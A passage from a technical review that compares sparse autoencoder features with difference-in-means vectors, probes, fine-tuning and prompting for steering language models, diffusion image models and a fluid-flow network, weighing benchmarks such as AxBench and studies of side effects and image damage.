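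One or two examples are also very few for a difference in means. Suppose the difference between two texts has a part of length 1 that reflects the concept and an unrelated part of length 3 at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to the concept's direction is then only 0.32. If the unrelated parts are independent, averaging 72 such differences shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.35 and raises the similarity to 0.94. Choosing a feature takes much less information. In principle, about 25 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 34 million features, while a steering vector requires estimating a separate number for every dimension of the layer.

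The test is therefore evidence that a ready-made dictionary helps when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues say that other methods may do as well or better with more examples. They did not measure what else each edit changed, so the comparison provides little evidence about how specific the edits' effects are.

When the paper appeared in May 2024, one AI safety researcher objected that its demonstrations were hand-picked and that it had no proper baseline. The researcher said a better experiment would start from a fixed list of changes to the model's behaviour, make each one with sparse features, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning, model editing and ordinary steering vectors. The researcher granted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because a sparse autoencoder needs a great deal of computation before the first edit.

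Others replied that it was important to test whether the method worked in a large model at all, and that outsiders could run the other experiments but not that test. Another reply was that steering with features found without labels might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. The first reply is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't address how the method compares with baselines.

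### Side effects in a study of social bias

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), researchers measured the effects of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political views. They varied each feature's strength from −20 to 20 and gave the steered model multiple-choice tests. Two tests covered general and biomedical knowledge, one measured nine kinds of social bias, and others asked for opinions on abortion and immigration.

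Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge, but accuracy fell steeply beyond that range. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

Within that range, many features had the effects their labels suggested, but some had other effects that were just as large. The table gives the changes Anthropic reported for an increase in strength from −5 to 5.

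| Feature | Effect on its own topic | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | |

The abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did. The abortion feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration, so examining the text that activates it would not have revealed this effect.

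One explanation is entanglement like that in face generators. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in the text people write, and the model may have learned to infer one from the other. In that case, even a direction that represented only opposition to abortion would affect both, because later layers would make the inference. Another possibility is that the label was too narrow. If the feature represented conservatism, the edit could be quite specific to that broader property. Anthropic warns that its automatic labels may be inaccurate. In either case, people who choose a feature by its label may change more than they intended.

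Turning up the "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" feature had a broad benefit, tending to lower all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on the bias test held steady.

The study showed that sparse-feature edits can have large side effects even when general knowledge is intact. It is less clear whether they have more or fewer side effects than other edits. In preliminary tests, prompting had comparable side effects, and Anthropic did not test labelled steering vectors.

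### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* compared sparse features with labelled vectors on a large scale. Its concepts came from descriptions that language models had written for features in Gemma Scope, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The benchmark used 500 descriptions for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each answer. The Gemma model wrote another 72 answers without the concept. The labelled methods learned a direction from these 144 examples, while the sparse autoencoder supplied the decoder vector of the matching feature. In the main test, the researchers added each vector to the activations in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the vector's source.

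They tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best one for each concept and method, and scored it on five other instructions. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so the score penalises the worst failures of specificity, such as a fluent answer about the concept that ignores the question.

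The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
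| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means vectors beat sparse features on both tasks. Their lead in steering was clear in the earlier layers (0.322 to 0.191 in layer 20 of the larger model) and small in the later ones (0.158 to 0.140 in layer 31). But both methods usually failed. The lowest nonzero score is 1, so sparse features' average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with them scored zero. For difference-in-means vectors, at least 76% did.

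ReFT-r1 also steers by adding one vector, and it scored more than three times as high as the sparse features. So adding a single vector can work much better than it does with these features if the vector is trained for the purpose. Generating the training examples cost less than a cent per concept.

AxBench also varied the steering strength and plotted how well the answers included the concept against how well they followed the instruction. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. For any given level of instruction-following, ReFT-r1 included the concept best. This comparison is the closest AxBench comes to measuring specificity of effect, and a labelled direction did best on it too.

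The researchers computed the principal component from each concept's positive examples, so it relied on labels too. Its low score therefore does not show that sparsity is better than variance at finding directions without labels.

AxBench takes its concepts from feature descriptions. This guarantees that each concept has a feature, but a feature may do badly because its description is wrong. The paper reports that the descriptions often concern particular words and miss more abstract meanings. To test this, it used the 144 examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost as high as for the labelled methods, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Better descriptions would probably fix detection, but a feature that detects a concept better does not necessarily steer better.

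Clamping the features, as Templeton and colleagues did, scored only 0.088. This is puzzling because clamping and adding should be almost the same edit at high strengths. The clamping formula printed in AxBench leaves out the encoder's threshold. As written, it would change the activation by varying amounts on tokens where the feature is off, which may explain the low score.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

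The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference-in-means vector but steered less than half as well. A classifier's direction includes corrections for unrelated properties, as in the earlier example of glasses and brightness. It also gives more weight to the parts of an activation that normally vary least.

Suppose text about a concept raises two numbers in the activation by 3 and 1 on average. Across ordinary text, the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. The second is the better clue, since it rises by two standard deviations while the first rises by 0.6. The best linear detector weights each number by its average rise divided by its variance, which gives weights of 3/25 = 0.12 and 1/0.25 = 4.

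The difference-in-means vector is (3, 1), with length 3.16. Scaled to the same length, the probe's vector is (0.09, 3.16). Adding the probe's vector hardly changes the first number, where most of the concept's effect lies, but moves the second by more than six standard deviations. Later layers then receive an activation unlike any that real text produces.

This doesn't explain why sparse features did worse than difference-in-means vectors, because decoder vectors are trained to reconstruct activations, not to classify them. A more likely reason is that one feature often covers only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features whose vectors are close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding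 neighbouring features that share a concept rather than using only the top few.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They tested whether a feature's output score, which measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the words most associated with it, predicts successful steering. For each feature in the two Gemma models, they generated 50 short texts and measured how often concept-related words appeared. When choosing the steering strength, they penalised text to which a language model assigned low probability.

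Discarding features with low output scores raised the average success rate, with random removal of the same number of features as the control. The benefit also appeared in the later layers. But features do well on this test by producing related words, and the output score already selects for something similar. The result is better evidence that the chosen features have an effect than that they leave other behavior unchanged.

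*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* directly compares sparse features with difference-in-means vectors on formatting, where success is easy to check. The researchers tried to make Gemma-2-9B answer in JSON, a structured data format, without being asked. Three features with JSON-related descriptions succeeded 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time, while a difference-in-means vector succeeded 97.6% of the time. For lower-case text, the vector succeeded 95.6% of the time, and two features whose descriptions had no obvious connection with lower case succeeded 91.1% and 92.2% of the time. Sparse features did better than the vectors on mathematical reasoning.

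The JSON vector had a side effect too, making every answer begin with "fastjson", the name of a software library. That word may account for part of the vector's effect, although putting "fastjson" in the prompt worked less well than the vector.

Features can be hard to use for steering even if they pass a test of their effect on the output. *Look Before You Steer* first discards features that barely change the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 and 46% of those in layer 36 did not respond at any strength tested.

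### Do better labels rescue sparse features?

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had put on posts at eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, on subjects from cooking to physics. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share was above a threshold. After dropping rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 feature-tag pairs with the most accurate predictions.

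At several sites, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. For the 9-billion-parameter model in that benchmark, LoRA averaged 0.602 and 0.580, while sparse features scored 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting still did better than the relabelled features.

The two studies differ in several ways besides the labels.

| | *AxBench*, larger model | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
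| Concepts | 500 automatic descriptions per layer | Tags that best matched a feature |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Edit | Addition | Clamping |
| Strengths tried | 14 multiples of the maximum activation | 20 fixed values from 100 to 575 |
| Instructions | 5 to choose the strength, 5 to score it | 20, divided repeatedly between the two purposes |

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature, and AxBench likewise chose one for each concept. AxBench describes this procedure and plots how the best strengths were distributed, which contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen's statement that it used one strength for all features.

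A control experiment by Jørgensen and Hansen also supports this conclusion. They used their procedure to choose steering strengths for 100 random features, keeping the features' original descriptions. The scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the procedure is unlikely to account for much of the improvement.

The concepts probably account for more. Prompting also scored higher with Stack Exchange tags than with the automatic descriptions, which suggests that simple topics such as "baseball" are easier for any method. Easier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the features also nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept.

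The results also depend on how features were selected. When AxBench used labelled examples to choose features, it had to find one for every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that had no good feature. Their results show that some features steer well, but AxBench shows that the feature for a given concept often doesn't. The AxBench results are the more relevant ones for someone who needs to change one particular behaviour, since they can't drop it if it has no good feature.

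Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. They did not build difference-in-means vectors for the tags, so the published scores can't show whether their features would beat such vectors. They took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it applied to different concepts. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another set of autoencoders.

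Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which is surprising if choosing features by their effect matters as much as Arad and colleagues argue. Perhaps a feature that closely matches a popular topic usually promotes words about that topic anyway.

Their sample answers also show that the AxBench score captures little about side effects. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. When asked to name a video channel about applying to graduate school, with a "dinosaur" feature turned up, it offered names for a channel about dinosaurs. Both answers scored 1.5, and the judge gave both full marks for following the instruction, even though the second had replaced the subject of the request.

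The judge could also be too harsh. A feature for "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge rated the concept as absent.

### Holding the total change fixed

A more direct test of specificity would make every edit change the model's output by the same total amount, then measure how much of that change served the intended purpose. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) did the first part of this in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, which compared eight ways of learning sparse features in eight language models. For each method, they adjusted the steering strength until the model's output probabilities shifted by a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then measured the change in the sentiment of generated text and in accuracy on questions that test truthfulness.

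An ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked near the bottom of the methods compared. In GPT-2 Small, it changed the probability of positive sentiment by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.167 for the method Kaneko and colleagues propose, which trains the features in each layer to predict those in the next. Their method led in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Features trained only to reconstruct activations therefore seem inefficient for steering, even compared with other sparse methods.

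The main comparison includes no difference-in-means vectors, so it can't show whether sparsity itself helps. Kaneko and colleagues also point out that two edits can shift the output equally without being equally specific. Both might improve sentiment by the same amount, while one only rewords the rest of the text and the other changes its facts.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, built each steering vector from many features, chosen to make the model's pattern of active features resemble that of a target set of texts. The model had to ask a question about a topic, and each vector was meant to make it ask one of seven kinds of question, such as a question about causes or about alternatives. A judge model picked the kind that best described each question, and the edit failed if the judge picked one of the other six.

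At the best steering strength for each of the seven kinds of question, Llama 3.1-8B produced the intended kind more than 90% of the time for four of them. Fluency fell at higher strengths. Steering Gemma-2-9B worked better than prompting it for the intended kind of question in five of the seven cases, so prompting does not always win, although it did in AxBench.

Morise had at least 10,000 example texts for each kind of question, enough to compute a precise difference-in-means vector and far more than the 72 positive examples per concept in AxBench. But the main experiments compare the method only with prompting and another sparse-feature method.

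## How do the methods compare on images and physical simulations?

Researchers developed most of the older editing methods on GANs and most sparse autoencoders on language models, so they rarely tried both on the same network. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of image generation, and researchers have edited diffusion models with difference-in-means vectors, principal components and sparse features.

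### Where can a diffusion model be edited?

In a GAN, a single latent code determines the picture. A diffusion model runs its network once per denoising step, and *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out that it therefore has a different latent space at each step. The network is often a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy picture to a small grid of activations, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) notes that some information therefore bypasses the bottleneck.

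Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, explain why two obvious places to edit don't work. Changing the starting noise distorts the picture. Changing the noise ε that the network predicts at each step has almost no effect, because the step uses the prediction twice:

x_next = √s_next · P + D

P = (x − √(1 − s) ε) / √s

D = √(1 − s_next) ε

Here x is the current noisy picture, P is the network's estimate of the finished picture, and D adds back most of the noise. The number s rises towards 1 as the picture becomes cleaner. If s goes from 0.50 to 0.51, raising one number in ε by 1 changes the first term by −0.714 and D by +0.700, for a total change of only −0.014.

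Kwon and colleagues avoided this cancellation by changing P and leaving D unchanged. In the bottleneck, they replaced the activation h with h + Δh. They trained a small network to find a Δh that made the picture match a text description, and measured the match with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into comparable vectors. The same Δh had the same effect on different pictures, and its size controlled the strength of the change. Adding several Δh vectors together changed several attributes.

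Eighty people compared the bottleneck edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred the bottleneck edits 95% of the time for ordinary changes to faces, such as a smile, and 63% of the time for changes that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Pixar characters.

### Dense directions in the bottleneck

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) applied the GAN methods to the bottleneck. Edits still worked, though more weakly, when the change was allowed to affect D as well. Swapping all the bottleneck activations between two faces exchanged features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. The bottleneck therefore encodes much of a picture's meaning, but not the whole picture.

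Principal components of the bottleneck activations changed pose, smile, gender and age, much as GANSpace's components did in GANs. Random directions of the same length had little effect. The components were harder to interpret in models trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms, which were less consistently aligned than the face photographs.

Haas and colleagues also computed difference-in-means vectors from generated faces labelled by a classifier. The vectors were entangled, so they subtracted from each one its overlap with the others, as Shen and colleagues had done in GANs. The table gives the CLIP-measured change in each attribute for two of the edits.

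| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original vector | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, overlap removed | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original vector | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, overlap removed | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses vector changed the age score twice as much as the glasses score. Subtraction removed most of the effect on age, but the new vector changed the hat score almost as much as the glasses score. Ageing a face still added glasses, even though the edit no longer had any component along the glasses vector. The same thing happened in StyleGAN, so this kind of entanglement isn't unique to GANs.

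### Directions in the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, changed a diffusion model's weights instead of its activations, so their method isn't steering in the strict sense. A slider is a small set of added weights, multiplied by a number α that the user can vary without retraining. To make one for age, they trained the added weights to shift the model's noise prediction by a multiple of

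ε("old person") − ε("young person")

This method also uses the difference between two contrasting examples. A single pair of prompts could give an entangled direction, such as an age slider that also changes race. To discourage this, the method adds up the differences over several pairs, each of which names the same race in both prompts.

The age and rust sliders both changed the picture less than Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by changing the prompt and adjusting the model's attention. The age slider raised the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the target description, by 3.93 points, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt. It changed the picture by 0.06 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, compared with 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. For making objects rusty, both methods raised the CLIP score by about 7.6, but the slider changed the picture by 0.09 on LPIPS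 and Prompt-to-Prompt by 0.25.

Gandikota and colleagues combined more than 50 sliders without degrading the pictures. They also made sliders from single StyleGAN channels, using pairs of faces from before and after changing the channel. A diffusion model could therefore learn to imitate controls that researchers had found in a GAN.

### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin et al. (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the same bottleneck. Changing one of its features at a single denoising step was enough to change the picture meaningfully.

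In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can produce a picture in one step. They chose the four most influential of the blocks that bring the text prompt into the picture, and trained a separate autoencoder on what each block adds to the activations. Each activation had 1,280 numbers, and each autoencoder had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts. A block's activations form a 16 × 16 grid, so users can paint a feature onto one part of a picture by adding its decoder vector only there. The features also worked when the model took four steps, and in the original SDXL model, which takes many more.

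To measure the features' effect, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny". A separate network outlined the animal in each picture. They ran the bunny prompt again, subtracting some features that were strong in the bunny and adding some that were strong in the pig. The test used 296 pairs in nine categories, including changes of colour, pose and style.

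The researchers compared sparse features with the model's own neurons and a form of activation steering that transferred the whole activation inside the outlines. For the same amount of visible change, sparse features brought the picture closer to the other prompt than the other methods did in every category except deleting objects, where the object often just moved.

Surkov and colleagues nevertheless call the simple steering method highly effective. As they transferred more features, the result approached that of transferring the whole activation, apart from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This is expected, since the features are parts of the same activation. Sparse features helped because the researchers could transfer only the most important ones. The test doesn't show whether sparse features would beat a vector averaged over many pairs, which would also drop much of what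 is particular to one picture, and it doesn't include principal components. *ELROND* (2026) applies both principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder to the same gradients from a diffusion model, and uses the autoencoder to get more interpretable directions.

### Removing styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used sparse features to stop a version of Stable Diffusion from drawing chosen styles and objects. They trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects, on activations from 50 denoising steps. Training required no labels, but they needed labeled pictures to choose the features for each concept, because they compared every feature's average strength on pictures with and without that concept. They selected about two features per object on average.

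Where a selected feature's strength f was above its overall average, they replaced it with

f' = γ μ f

where μ is its average strength on pictures of the concept and γ is a negative number. If f = 3, μ = 2 and γ = −1, the new strength is −6. This goes well beyond switching the feature off, and resembles the negative clamping that Templeton and colleagues tried.

The benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, uses classifiers to check whether the unwanted concept is gone and whether the other styles and objects are still recognisable. SAeUron averaged 97.9% for styles, ahead of 91.2% for the next best method. It scored 83.7% for objects, behind SalUn, which retrains selected weights and scored 94.3%.

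These scores have a serious weakness, because a classifier also fails to recognise a horse if the edit has ruined the picture. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how often removing objects ruined pictures. They used a vision-language model to check for grey patches and other obvious damage, which it found in 1–2% of unedited pictures.

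They also tested a simple alternative that uses the sparse features only to detect the unwanted object. The method then replaces the activation at each detected location with one copied from elsewhere in the same picture.

| Autoencoder | Damaged after steering | Damaged after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia (trained with labels) | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE (trained with labels) | 43.1% | 22.5% |
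| Surkov and colleagues' | 61.0% | 8.0% |

People judged the steered pictures even more harshly. In a sample of 150 images, most of the 18 raters found damage in 91% of the pictures steered with SAEmnesia, compared with 10% after replacement.

The edited activations were often far too long. Typical activations had a length of around 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000. With SAeUron's median setting, 51% of the edited activations had lengths that never occurred in the unedited model. Weaker edits caused less damage but left the object partly visible.

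Labels didn't prevent the damage, so it probably comes more from the size of the edit than from how the autoencoder learned its features. An equally large step along a difference-in-means vector might do similar damage, but Cassano and colleagues did not test one. The autoencoder's reconstruction error may also contribute. Cywiński and Deja write that SAeUron adds this error back after the edit, but Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron leaves it out.

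Replacing activations can remove an object but has no obvious way to add one or to make a face slightly older. On SDXL Turbo it reduced the damage but seldom removed the unwanted object, which the classifier failed to recognise in only 14% of pictures, the same as with steering.

Cassano and colleagues compare their result with *AxBench*, where sparse features also steered poorly. Other recent work changes the autoencoder. *CASL* (2026) uses labels to learn a linear mapping between sparse features and named concepts, and *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the separate autoencoders for different parts of the network with one.

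### Grouping features to make them usable

A 2024 experiment applied a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's image vectors instead of a diffusion model's own activations. Some diffusion models, including Kandinsky 2.2, can generate a picture from such a vector, so editing the vector changes the picture. Each vector had 1,280 numbers, and the autoencoder had 81,920 features and was trained on 5 million images.

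A single image could have hundreds of active features, several of which represented the same concept, such as a cat. Each captured a different nuance, so changing one had little effect on the concept as a whole. A sparser autoencoder used fewer features for each concept but reconstructed the image less accurately.

The experimenter therefore grouped the active features of each image. A clustering algorithm, k-means, put features with similar decoder vectors together, and a threshold on total strength ruled out groupings that contained very weak groups. Users could then turn each group up or down as a unit. If a group contains m features, multiplying all their strengths by c changes the vector e to

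e' = e + (c − 1)(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m)

The sum in brackets is one vector, so this is the ordinary additive edit. Grouping combines many sparse features into a single dense direction, computed separately for each image. Upchurch and colleagues also computed a new vector for every photograph, but they needed labelled examples, which this method doesn't require.

The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measurements of side effects. Names were a problem here too. The demonstration described a big cat as a tiger, but one reader pointed out that it was a leopard, since the generated animals were spotted or black and never striped.

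### Are GAN codes easier to control?

Another reader argued that GAN codes are more convenient than sparse features because one can recover the code of an existing image exactly, draw new codes from a known distribution, interpret each number and edit it with a slider, all with a single run of the generator. The reader also thought that GAN codes handle rare yes-or-no properties badly, and that sparse features might do better.

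The claim about recovering codes is wrong for real photographs. Kwon and colleagues write that finding a photograph's exact GAN code is often difficult and causes unexpected changes in appearance. A diffusion model without random noise in its steps can run backwards from a photograph to starting noise that reproduces it almost perfectly. But editing that noise works poorly, so an exact code isn't necessarily useful. *Expanding the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2022) represents each photograph with 18 lists of 512 numbers, instead of the single list that StyleGAN normally uses.

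A GAN's random codes come from a distribution that its designers chose, whereas a random combination of sparse features may not match any activation that the network would produce. Only some GANs have codes in which each number has a meaning, as Voynov and Babenko's ratings of single coordinates showed. Diffusion models now also have sliders, through Concept Sliders, and single-step generation, through SDXL Turbo.

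Suppose a rare property, such as wearing an eyepatch, appears in 1% of faces. A GAN could add an eyepatch whenever a particular normally distributed coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. That coordinate would have no effect on the other 99% of faces unless it also controlled something else. With only 512 coordinates, training strongly favors sharing them between properties. A sparse feature can stay at zero for 99% of faces while other features use the same dimensions.

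Results from StyleGAN2 suggest that this problem comes more from the random code than from GANs in general. Wu and colleagues found single style channels that control details such as earrings. *Generative Fields* (2025) likewise finds that edits to pose and expression depend mainly on a few channels.

The results from diffusion models only partly support the other half of the argument. About two sparse features were enough to detect whether a picture contained a given object, which is a yes-or-no property. Yet SAeUron removed objects less successfully than styles, and often damaged the picture. Sparse features may represent such properties compactly without controlling them well.

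A direct comparison would need a sparse autoencoder trained on a GAN, and there seems to be no published example. Training one on a GAN's random codes is unlikely to help, because they have no sparse structure to find. StyleGAN's second codes or the activations of later layers would be better candidates. *Expanding the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* uses a sparsity penalty, but applies it to the editing direction for a labelled attribute, so that each edit changes few numbers.

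### One procedure on three sets of directions

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the directions it used. They used a neural network that simulates fluid flowing past a cylinder and forming whirlpools behind it at regular intervals. Such a network can predict the right pattern but gradually get ahead of the real flow or fall behind it. They aimed to shift the pattern in time without retraining the network.

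The network represents the fluid at each point of a mesh with 128 numbers. Hu and colleagues described these activations in three ways:

- with the 1,024 features of a sparse autoencoder, about 88% of which were zero at any time and place
- with principal components
- with the original 128 numbers.

A fixed vector can't shift an oscillation in time, so they used a rotation. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. After compressing each feature's pattern over the mesh into eight numbers per frame, they rotated the matching numbers p and q of each pair by an angle φ:

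p' = p cos φ − q sin φ

q' = p sin φ + q cos φ

If p = cos θ and q = sin θ, this gives p' = cos(θ + φ) and q' = sin(θ + φ), which is the same oscillation further along in its cycle. To move it forward by a third of a cycle, φ is 120 degrees, and the pair (1, 0) becomes (−0.5, 0.87). The angle φ could vary smoothly over time. For each pair, an optimiser chose eight numbers to describe the angle by comparing the result with the target flow.

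The target was the network's own prediction, shifted by eight frames, or about a third of a cycle. The table gives the reduction in squared error for the horizontal velocity, over the whole flow and in the region behind the cylinder.

| Directions rotated | Whole flow | Behind the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 26.1% | 35.0% |
| Principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Original numbers | 4.1% | 7.5% |

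Sparse features clearly did best. The researchers tried 15 settings for each set of directions and reported the best one, choosing and testing it on the same simulation. This probably inflates all three results, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because even the worst setting for sparse features reduced the error by 21.3%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the lead to sparsity, arguing that sparse features separate the whirlpools from the rest of the flow, while each principal component mixes them with other things. The number of features may also explain the lead. There are 523,776 possible pairs among 1,024 features but only 8,128 among 128, so the search had many more chances to find a good match. Testing a dictionary of 1,024 directions without the sparsity penalty would help separate these explanations.

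The corrections were also modest. Without an edit, the prediction had a normalised error of 1.154. All three sets of directions reduced it, sparse features to 0.993 and the other two to 1.058 and 1.131. Hu and colleagues write that only sparse features brought the prediction closer to the target, because only they lowered the error below 1, but this misreads the measure. By the paper's definition, predicting zero everywhere would score 1, so even the best correction left an error about as large as the target itself.

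Hu and colleagues also tried the usual ways of steering with sparse features. Adding a constant had no effect, multiplying features by a constant increased the squared error by 119%, and clamping them increased it by 494%. Clamping failed because a feature held at a fixed value can't oscillate. The multiplication result suggests a problem with the optimisation, since the optimiser could have chosen a factor of 1 and left the prediction unchanged. These results are not evidence against clamping a feature for a lasting property, such as the topic of a text.

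The experiment covers one flow, one time shift and one network, and the optimiser could see the whole target. Reading the network's original prediction eight frames later would have matched that target exactly, so the task was useful only for comparing directions. The experiment shows that sparse features can beat principal components under the same edit, which *AxBench* could not establish. Hu and colleagues did not include a direction built from labels, so their result does not show whether sparse features would beat one.

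## What does discovery at scale add?

Most steering tests begin with a property chosen in advance, such as a smile, a topic or an answer in JSON. Sparse autoencoders might be worth training even if they do worse than other methods on many of these tests, because one training run produces a long list of directions that nobody had to specify. Earlier researchers had also found directions in image generators without using labels, but usually no more than a few hundred at a time.

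### How long is the list?

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had very different shares of dead features.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

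The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many features in use. Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a feature that activates once in 100 million tokens on average has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. But Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features, so they evidently regard some as wasted capacity.

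About 12 million usable directions would still be far more than anyone could label by hand, but they would add little if the model's neurons already provided the same list. Templeton and colleagues therefore compared a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a sample of 50 neurons, most were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

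In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. If Cammarata is right, researchers could discover concepts by examining the neurons themselves, without training a dictionary, though a readable neuron might not steer well.

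### A cost paid once

Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary spreads the work of finding directions over many concepts. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but it happens once, and looking up a feature afterwards takes little. A method that relies on labelled examples needs a new set for every concept.

To look up a feature for a concept, the researcher runs a prompt that involves the concept through the model, ranks the features by how active they are, and reads other texts that activate the top few. Often these features concern punctuation or particular words, so a few more prompts help narrow the list. Suppose a reply that flatters a poet activates features for flattery, poetry and exclamation marks. A reply that flatters a chef rules out the poetry feature, and a critical reply full of exclamation marks rules out the exclamation mark feature. The prompts work as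 a very small labelled data set, but the researcher uses them to choose among existing directions instead of computing a new one.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of labels. If training a dictionary costs C, looking up a feature costs s and building a labelled direction costs l, the dictionary is cheaper for N concepts when

N (l − s) > C

Suppose the dictionary's cost, C, is $100,000 and lookups are almost free. If people write the examples at $10 per concept, the dictionary pays off after 10,000 concepts. If a language model writes them for a cent per concept, which is more than they cost in *AxBench*, the dictionary pays off only after 10 million. The dictionary therefore saves much less than it would have when people had to collect every example, except for users who download one that someone else trained.

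However, easily written examples don't help someone who doesn't know which concepts to write them for. Templeton and colleagues also make this argument, saying that a dictionary can uncover associations that researchers would not have predicted. Their example is the "internal conflict" feature, which they used to make Claude 3 Sonnet respond that it could not forget a word.

### Using features to find unknown concepts

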